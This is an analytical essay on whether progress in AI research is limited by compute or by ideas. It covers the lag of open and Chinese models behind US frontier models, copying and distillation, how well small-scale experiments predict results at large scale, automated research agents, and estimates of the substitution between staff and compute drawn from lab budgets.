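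The table supports part of this. By August 2025, OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b, which is about as capable as the updated R1 and took a similar amount of compute. OpenAI had plenty of chips, so a lab doesn't have to be short of them to reach that efficiency. But the general trend doesn't explain all of DeepSeek's gain. Epoch AI's researchers have estimated that software improves three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, an eightfold saving takes a year and a half to two years, but DeepSeek trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only three months. Part of the difference may come from timing, since labs were only beginning to learn how to train reasoning models, and reasoning training gave an unusually large boost.

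Amodei's argument also doesn't settle whether compute or ideas limit progress. A general fall in costs shows that ideas reduce the compute needed for training, but not how many experiments it took to find those ideas.

### The lag of Chinese and open models

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is a more recent test. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 10²⁵ operations, three times V3's total but still well below Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model is three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning.

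Several outside groups have measured such lags by estimating how long ago the leaders had the capabilities that the followers have now. Most compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and which now come largely from Chinese labs. Epoch AI uses its ECI, and in October 2026 it published a separate result for cyber skills on its page *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, counts the months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates the position of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

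| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, October 2025, ECI | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026, ECI | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, 2026, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, 2026, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
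| AISI | Open models of January to September 2025, cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, ECI | 4 to 5 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026, cyber | 6 to 7 |

The measured lag varies by a factor of two depending on the choice of test. It is longer on private benchmarks, probably because developers can train on tasks that resemble public ones or let the public questions leak into their training data. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag on real work is longer still. It also warns that some private tests may overstate the lag, because they run open models through outside providers whose faulty set-ups may lower the scores.

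Sources also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. On the WeirdML team's measure, it was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues find that it is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, and in each era open models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first leading model. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for coding agents. Both findings can be right, because open models can match the first model of an era sooner and still be far behind the newest. The SemiAnalysis team still prefers Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on its benchmarks.

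AISI found a shorter lag than in 2025, but the lag depends on the type of task. On 70 short cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't a leading cyber model even when it was new. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

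These figures cover only what the followers have already matched. In assessing Kimi K3, scaling01 also projected that the fastest Chinese labs would need eight to nine months to equal Mythos Preview. Measured lags are also shorter when American labs hold back their best models for safety testing, because lags are counted from release.

### Copying and distillation

The argument that ideas made up for a shortage of chips assumes that those ideas, and whatever else helped, came from the labs that were short of chips. But labs that are behind can also copy their rivals' methods and train on their rivals' outputs, a practice loosely called distillation.

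A leading lab has to try many approaches that fail, but a rival can skip much of that search once it knows that an approach works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team with limited public information built a similar system. The team's system scored 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much training compute. After OpenAI released o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute.

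A lab that copies well can seem to have replaced compute with ideas, even though another lab ran the experiments. But copying has limits. A new training run takes perhaps three months, during which the leading lab makes further progress, and American labs can copy DeepSeek's published methods too. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to experiment even though they can copy.

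Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the strongest models belong to their rivals. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could come to 100 billion tokens. Distillation can work with far fewer tokens. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to transfer R1's reasoning into smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model then solved 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 29%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute a lab needs for broad capabilities several times over, though it calls the evidence patchy and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold.

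As a rough calculation, suppose software improves three- to fourfold a year and training runs grow at the same rate. Each year's leading models then have the equivalent of nine to sixteen times the compute of the previous year's, and a lab with equally good methods but a tenth of the training compute would be ten to thirteen months behind. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to only a two- to fivefold gap in compute. To stay that close with a tenth of the compute, the lab must get two to five times as much from each operation as its rivals do. It could do this with better methods of its own or, if Epoch AI's estimate is right, through distillation alone.

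One way to separate the two is to look at skills that American models don't readily display, where a lab that relied on distillation should be weakest. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks later, though those benchmarks weren't mainly tests of dangerous cyber skills. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. This evidence is suggestive at most, because K3's developers may have put less effort into hacking skills, and the lags that AISI measured for other open models on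 cyber tasks are not much longer than the general ones.

Which explanation is right matters for the wider question because a lab that is behind can use other labs' experiments in place of its own, but the leading lab and the field as a whole can't. If every lab lost nine tenths of its chips, there would be no better-equipped rival to learn from. A software-only intelligence explosion would have to happen at the frontier, so evidence about followers applies to it only to the extent that they found their own methods.

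### Scarcity and the direction of research

A shortage of compute may also change what researchers work on. Much of what is new in V4 reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts. Some of its layers merge the cached entries of neighbouring tokens and then use only the most relevant ones, while others merge many more tokens and use all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed. These changes mainly reduce the resources needed to run a model, and a sceptic can say that they bring DeepSeek no closer to the frontier.

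Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had the most compute. Smaller labs have a reason to try unproven ways of saving compute because they lose less when a run fails, while the largest labs tend to keep to training methods they trust. Some methods also save more compute at larger scale, so the labs with the most chips benefit most.

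DeepSeek answers that handling long contexts with less compute lets models reason for longer and take on longer tasks, which would raise capability as well as cut costs. More efficient methods also free chips for other experiments. The record of past inventions doesn't show whether compute or talent produced them, because the richest labs have had more compute and also hire the most sought-after researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. The record also doesn't show whether the inventions needed large experiments or just happened at labs with enough compute to run them.

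### What a wider compute gap would do to the lag

A steady lag is weak evidence for either view, because the compute gap may have been steady too. Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap between American and Chinese labs hasn't changed much, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. In the growth equation Whitfill and Wu use, a lagging lab finds its next improvement more easily, as long as ideas get harder to find over time. If all inputs grow at the same rate in both countries, the lag settles at a constant length, whether or not labour can easily replace compute.

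The next few years could be more informative. American companies are building data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, while Chinese labs are held back by export controls and a lagging domestic chip industry. They may partly get around these limits by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and could well widen, and Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has already suggested that the gap in AI between the two countries is growing.

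If research is compute-bound, Chinese labs' methods should then improve more slowly than American ones, and the lag should lengthen after some delay. If research is idea-bound, their methods should keep pace, but the lag would still lengthen somewhat because their final training runs would be smaller. At the growth rates used above, widening the compute gap from tenfold to thirtyfold would add five or six months to the lag even if both sides' methods stayed equally good. Only a larger increase would point to a shortage of experiments. If copying and distillation explain most of the followers' success, the lag could stay roughly constant while leaders sell access to their best models, then jump when they stop.

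Comparing models trained with the same amount of compute would therefore be more useful than comparing release dates. If Chinese models kept matching or beating American models trained with equal compute, while Chinese labs had fewer and fewer chips for experiments, that would be good evidence that ideas can replace experiment compute, provided distillation didn't explain it.

This test may not stay useful for long. As AI systems take over more research, a lab with more chips can also run more AI systems that do research. Epoch AI thinks this advantage is still modest and expects it to grow within a few years. A lengthening lag would then fit both views, because the extra chips would provide research labour as well as run experiments.

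## Whether new methods can be found in small experiments

DeepSeek tried latent attention in a full training run before relying on it for V3, but a smaller experiment might have been enough. The size of experiment researchers need largely determines whether AI research is more like software development or an experimental science. Trials are cheap if researchers can test an idea on eight chips and trust the result to hold in a run on tens of thousands, but every trial needs expensive hardware if they can judge a method only in runs close to the size of the largest.

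Whitfill and Wu's conclusions about fixed hardware also depend on how large useful experiments have to be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers already extrapolate from very small scales and may learn to do it better.

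### How labs test a method at rising sizes

Labs usually try a new method on a series of small models before they risk a large run on it. They train models of several sizes with the old method and with the new one, and record the error of each. For a given method, error tends to fall with training compute C along a curve of this form:

L = E + a·C^(−b)

E is the error that no amount of compute removes. Researchers fit a and b to their results, then extend both curves to the size of the run they are planning.

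The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given error. If both methods have the same exponent b, the gain is the same at every size, so the gain measured in a small test also holds for a large run. If the old method has exponent b₁ and the new one b₂, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − b₁/b₂).

Suppose a new method halves the compute needed in a small test, and its exponent is 0.10 against 0.08 for the old one. In a run with 100,000 times as much compute, the new method would cut the compute needed by a factor of 20. But if the researchers had measured the old exponent as 0.09, they would have predicted a factor of only about six. If the two true exponents were swapped, the new method would need about nine times as much compute as the old one in the large run.

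An error of this kind misled much of the field for two years. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small runs to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data, and they recommended adding data slowly. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of Kaplan's models, parameters left out of the count, and a warm-up phase kept at the same length for every run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested and differ only at larger ones, so a direct comparison in Kaplan's range would have shown little difference.

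Small tests can also mislead because the best settings change with model size. One example comes from nanochat, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program for training small language models. According to Mintlify's copy of its documentation, the program's batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, suited a 12-layer model, but doubling it for a 26-layer model cut training time by 5.2%. Other problems appear only in long runs, such as the growing weights that eroded Muon's advantage at Moonshot.

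### The compute behind methods already in use

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on how much computing it takes to find new methods. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, that were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware used, which the table converts into H100 chips at his rate of about 1,000 trillion operations a second per chip.

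| Innovation | Year | Operations in experiments | Hardware (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind modern language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training memory among chips | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P, which combines several ways of splitting a model | 2021 | negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
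| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not available |
| FP8-LM, training in 8 bits | 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 16 |
| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | not available |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not available |

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. Either a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100 chips would have allowed about half of them. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation. Most of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a model to check the result, though testing some of them took hundreds of chips for a short time. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

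His figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed each method at scale, but the researchers could probably have managed with less compute if they had been short of it. The failures alone don't overturn the result. By his figures, a cap of 2 × 10²¹ operations would have allowed 21 of the 36 innovations. If unpublished trials had meant that every innovation took ten times as much compute, the cap would still have allowed 15.

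The age of the innovations makes more difference. That cap would have allowed none of the eight from 2024, and seven of those took more than 1,500 times as much compute as the Transformer, the exception being the adjustable bonus that DeepSeek uses to balance its experts. Barnett's "half" therefore combines older innovations that took little compute with recent ones that took much more. Researchers in 2024 may have used more compute because they had more, or ideas that can be tested with little compute may be running out. The catalogue is not enough to separate these explanations.

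Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If both figures are right, published experiments have been getting smaller relative to the largest runs. Even the entry in the catalogue that used the most compute, multi-token prediction, took only about 12% as much as V3's final run. These figures are evidence that experiments don't have to grow as fast as the largest runs. However, Barnett had no data on methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret, and those labs may run much larger experiments.

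### Gains that grow with scale

A method that takes little compute to find may still need a great deal of compute to be useful. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared hundreds of published models and estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible.

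They began with a small Transformer and removed one improvement at a time, such as a newer way of encoding word order or a better optimiser. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time), gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9. Estimates from other research for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

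Gundlach and colleagues then compared how the designs improve with size, using Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. A Transformer with modern components and one with the components of 2017 improved at almost the same rate, so the modern components give a roughly constant gain at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly than the Transformer. It needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

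Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a 352-fold gain for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's recipe. Moving to Chinchilla's recipe multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all the improvements that don't depend on scale multiply it by only another 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the original estimate is 6.5 times larger. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the combined gain. In the 2024 study, the Transformer accounted for only about a fifth of all progress.

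In a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the same methods would have given only about a twentyfold gain, less than hardware improved over a similar period. Karpathy's experience with GPT-2 is consistent with slower progress at small sizes. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* he reports that a run that cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019 costs $73 seven years later. That is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware, while Epoch AI estimates three- to fourfold a year from software alone. This is weak evidence because he thinks his figure understates the true rate and because prices are only a rough guide to compute.

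These results affect how much progress to credit to researchers. If a method's gain grows with compute, a field that builds ever larger models will appear to have ever better algorithms, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use mixture of experts. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency rises about 63% a year. Measured against ordinary Transformers, it stays twice as high. A lab with fixed hardware would not get the part of past "algorithmic progress" that came from growth in compute, so historical rates may overstate what more research labour could achieve alone.

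The study's main weakness is that it, too, extrapolates a very long way from small models. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain, though the exact multiples changed. Few people have studied how to train LSTMs at scale, and better settings might narrow their gap with Transformers. Researchers long thought SGD, an older optimiser, was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until someone found settings that made the difference very small. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, so it can't establish whether newer methods depend on scale in the same way.

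### How both findings can be right

Barnett measured how much compute it took to develop a method, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute the method later saved. The Transformer is an extreme case on both measures. Its inventors developed it on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100, and it produced the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study. They could develop it on so little hardware because it already did better in small experiments. The gain was smaller in those experiments than at larger scale, but it was enough to justify a larger test.

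DeepMind had to train larger models to find the Chinchilla result, because the two recipes perform alike on small ones. Its experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute as those for the Transformer. A method that makes small models worse and large ones better would be even harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, which exposes a gap in Barnett's evidence. If every team that tried such a method dropped it after a small test, it never entered Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and can't appear in his catalogue, and nobody knows how many useful methods labs have lost this way.

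The two studies also count different things. Several of the innovations Barnett counts make hardware do the same calculations faster, while Gundlach and colleagues count only savings in the number of calculations. FlashAttention, for instance, is important in practice but counts as no gain on their measure.

The studies suggest that small experiments can find many good candidates, but that larger runs are needed to rank them and to find methods whose benefits appear only at scale. With fixed hardware, a large AI workforce could find candidates considerably faster. It would help much less if the best remaining ideas require large experiments, as Chinchilla did, rather than small ones, as the Transformer did.

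### Automated searches on small models

Small experiments suit automation because an AI agent can run hundreds of them and get a clear score each time. The NanoGPT speedrun also consists of small experiments with clear scores, although people have found most of the improvements that made its training run nearly twenty times faster. Muon, an optimizer from the speedrun, has worked in a model more than a hundred times larger, though only after corrections.

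The largest reported speed-ups come from a task that Anthropic gives to each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

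Anthropic warns that 52 is not a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 adds that the model trained in this task runs on an ordinary processor instead of AI chips. Much of the difficulty of a frontier run is coordinating thousands of chips, which this task doesn't involve. The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude has become better at rewriting and timing code, but almost no evidence about whether new training methods found on small models work on large ones.

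Karpathy's "autoresearch" is a closer test of that. Fortune (2026) reported that he let an agent experiment on a small language model for two days, and that the agent tried 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Together, those 20 made a larger model train 11% faster. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and that its changes cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. So the gains transferred to a larger model, even in a program that an expert had already tuned by hand. But a model that trains in two hours on eight chips is still tiny, and doubling the number of layers is a small increase compared with scaling up to a frontier model.

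Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, extended the approach to nine goals, such as using fewer parameters, less data or less memory. Each search could run up to 100 experiments of at most ten minutes each on a single chip. In one search, Claude Opus 5, following a simple procedure that tested one change at a time, cut the time needed to reach a set quality from 600 seconds to 210. They then gave the discoveries to a new search, which could combine and modify them, and trained the resulting program for an hour. It reached a training error of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program with the same computation. The ideas therefore remained useful in a run six times as long, although the second search had adapted them and the model was no larger.

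A short time limit can also favour designs that suit only short runs. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents improved nanochat under a five-minute limit, and the last improvement they accepted was to remove layers. A shallower model can process more text in that time, but this advantage may disappear when training lasts for weeks. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) found that all 41 of an agent's innovations worked when transferred between kinds of data. However, the models had about 8.6 million parameters, and the study does not show whether the innovations would work in larger ones.

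Some results have failed to transfer even across small increases in scale. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then one with 22 million. Blending pairs of training images made the smaller model worse by 0.68 percentage points but the larger one better by 0.77. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, so its size may not be the cause. The agent reused its old settings and did not check them until a person told it to.

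Anthropic reports a failure closer to the frontier. Its agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, but their result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". This is a single case from safety research rather than work on training efficiency, but it is the only one of these automated searches with a reported test at production scale.

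AI systems might reduce the need for large tests by learning to predict their results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gave language models the records of past experiments and asked them which untried changes would work best. In one test, a model chose among changes to the Qwen3 language model. Records from three other training projects reduced the gap between its choice and the best available one by 78%, compared with having no records. This form of research judgement could replace some experiments. But the records themselves come from experiments, and the study's full collection of more than 2,600 took over 171,000 hours on H100 chips.

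## Whether lab output follows staff or compute

Searches on small models show what researchers can find with little compute, but not how much a whole lab would gain from more staff or more chips. Labs' budgets are indirect evidence of that, because every lab has to decide how much to spend on staff and how much on chips. Another approach is to compare each lab's output with its staff and compute.

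### What a research budget implies

A lab that minimises its costs shifts money between staff and compute until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount to progress. An input's share of the budget then measures how much that input contributes at the margin.

In 2024, OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so 1% more staff would have cost $7 million and 1% more compute $10 million. If an extra dollar added as much to research effort when spent on compute as on staff, 1% more compute would have added 10/7 as much as 1% more staff. If 1% more of both also raises research effort by 1%, compute accounts for 59% of that increase and staff for 41%, the same as their shares of the $1.7 billion. Under these assumptions, OpenAI gained from both inputs, so it was neither purely compute-bound nor purely idea-bound.

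These shares correspond to α and 1 − α in the CES formula, and they depend on what counts as research spending. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill find that compute's share rises from 59% to about 75% when they count only research staff, add pay in company stock and include a broader set of research costs.

The compute figure is even less certain. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI also spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. The $1 billion for research is an accounting charge that spreads a larger cost over several years, and Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion of research and development compute. Only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models, even though these included the run for GPT-4.5,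 which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The remaining $4.5 billion, roughly, paid for experiments, unreleased models and the production of training data.

The table shows how much these choices matter. The higher figure for staff assumes that salaries make up 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu do in their study of labs' spending. The last column assumes σ = 1.

| Staff costs | Compute costs | Compute's share | Research effort with ten times the labour |
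|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion | 59% | × 2.6 |
| $0.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 87% | × 1.4 |
| $1.75 billion | $1.0 billion | 36% | × 4.3 |
| $1.75 billion | $4.5 billion | 72% | × 1.9 |

All four rows describe the same company in the same year. The underlying figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. They are also old, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than seven times the 2024 total. Much of that compute will serve users, but if research takes a constant fraction of the spending, OpenAI's pay bill would have to grow as fast to keep its share.

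Smaller labs also spend most of their research compute on something other than final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock exchange listing documents of two Chinese labs. In a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Zhipu AI spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. OpenAI's share was 9.6%. Someone who thinks research is compute-bound can point to how much labs pay for exploration, while someone who thinks it is idea-bound can answer that much of the exploration leads nowhere and that better judgement about what to run would save a large part of the money. Both views predict roughly this split.

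### The pay offers of 2025

In 2025, labs competed for well-known researchers by offering them very high pay. One reader of Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks judged that Meta's spending on pay had come within a factor of ten of its spending on compute. A lab that pays one researcher $100 million could instead rent 50 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, about eighteen times what DeepSeek used to train V3.

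Large pay offers to a few researchers make sense if progress is limited by ideas, since their judgement could improve a lab's results as much as a large cluster would. They also make sense if progress is limited by compute. When two inputs are complements and one becomes abundant, the other becomes more valuable, so a lab that has just bought billions of dollars' worth of compute will pay a lot for people who can use it well. Someone who makes $5 billion of experiments a year 2% more valuable is worth $100 million a year to the lab, even if a thousand more such people would add little.

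Labs may have other reasons to pay so much. Another reader of the note argued that famous researchers attract investors, who have few other ways to judge a lab's talent, so hiring them is partly a way to get more compute. The reader also pointed out that a lab earns most of its profit while it sells a better model than anyone else, so even a small gain in speed can be worth a large sum. High pay therefore shows that labs expect to earn a lot from these researchers, but it does not show that the researchers speed up progress in the same proportion.

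### What changing prices imply

Budget shares in a single year can't reveal σ, but labs' responses to changing prices can. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a lab will buy more compute per employee, and it will buy much more if compute easily replaces labour. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive this relation for a lab that minimises its costs:

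ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same. With σ = 0.5, compute per employee rises about threefold, and compute's share of the budget falls. With σ = 1, compute per employee rises tenfold, and compute's share stays the same. With σ = 2, compute per employee rises a hundredfold, and compute's share rises.

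Whitfill and Wu fitted this relation to data on DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They report 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25. They took headcounts from the data firm PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff, and chip prices from rental rates. They took wages from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The fit gives σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once they allow for errors in the data.

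Their second version assumes that researchers learn from experiments whose size grows in proportion to the lab's largest training runs. The experiments can be a thousandth of the size of those runs, as long as that fraction stays constant. This version therefore changes one input to the number of such experiments the lab can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. It gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the result is compatible with zero, at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

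A hypothetical lab shows how the same history can support both answers. Wages stay constant, while the price of compute falls to a tenth. The lab's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and largest training run each grow a thousandfold.

| | Input is compute | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity per employee | 100 times as much | a tenth as many |
| Price relative to wages | a tenth as high | 100 times as high |
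| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

In both columns, the lab's spending on compute grows a hundredfold and its spending on staff grows tenfold. If the price of compute fell, this shift suggests that the lab took advantage of the lower price to use compute where it might have used people. If the price rose, it suggests that the lab paid more because it couldn't do without the experiments.

The method can fail altogether between these two cases. If the experiments in the invented lab had grown only tenfold, their price would have stayed the same, and there would be no way to measure how the lab responds to a change in price. Real labs may be in this position, since Barnett's catalogue of published innovations suggests that experiments have grown, but more slowly than the largest training runs.

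### Weaknesses of the two estimates

The second estimate is less reliable than its small standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends only on whether staff numbers changed with the relative price of compute, for a given amount of training compute. They hardly did, which gives a σ near zero. Whitfill and Wu admit in a footnote that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

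The same assumption weakens an argument for preferring the second version. Whitfill and Wu reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate changes completely. But they derived research compute from training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Adding it would probably change the estimate even if the first version were correct.

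One critic calculated that the method gives OpenAI only about $30 million of research compute over 2023 and 2024, while the reported figure for 2024 alone is $1 billion or more. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error doesn't matter if it is unrelated to prices, because σ depends only on how the ratio of compute to staff changes. That is correct, but the error may well have grown as compute became cheaper, if labs began using a larger share of their compute outside final runs.

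Better algorithms also let a lab do more with each chip, so the price of useful compute fell faster than rental prices did. If algorithms in the invented lab had become ten times as efficient, useful compute per employee would have risen a thousandfold while its price fell a hundredfold, and σ would be 1.5 instead of 2. This correction moves the first estimate towards 1 but not below it. The second estimate stays the same because better algorithms don't change the number of near-frontier experiments.

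Both versions assume that labs had found the cheapest mix of staff and compute. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. A cost-minimising lab with those returns would spend two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute, but the critic thought Anthropic spent only about a quarter as much. If these guesses are even roughly right, budget shares are a poor guide to what each input contributes. Labs might be far from the best mix because they can rent chips faster than they can recruit and train people, and Whitfill and Wu accept that this would bias their estimates.

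The data, like the manufacturing studies, include no case in which staff suddenly became much faster or cleverer, so the estimates may not apply to AI systems that do research.

Another objection is that if better software reduces the compute needed for experiments and for AI labour at the same rate, both inputs grow together on fixed hardware. Growth can then accelerate without limit when φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu accepted this for the version in which compute is the input. If experiments have to grow with the largest training run, the benefit cancels out unless the lab stops enlarging its models.

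The two estimates are therefore most useful for identifying the first question to answer, which is how fast experiments must grow to remain informative. They are too fragile to show that σ is far above 1 or close to 0.

### Comparing models with the compute behind them

A more direct approach is to compare labs' models with the compute that went into them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts:

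log-odds of the score = β·log(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures methods that the whole field shares. The developer term captures a lab's own techniques, or "secret sauce", and the remainder captures whatever is particular to one model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first period and the last, or about 3.4-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of three- to fourfold.

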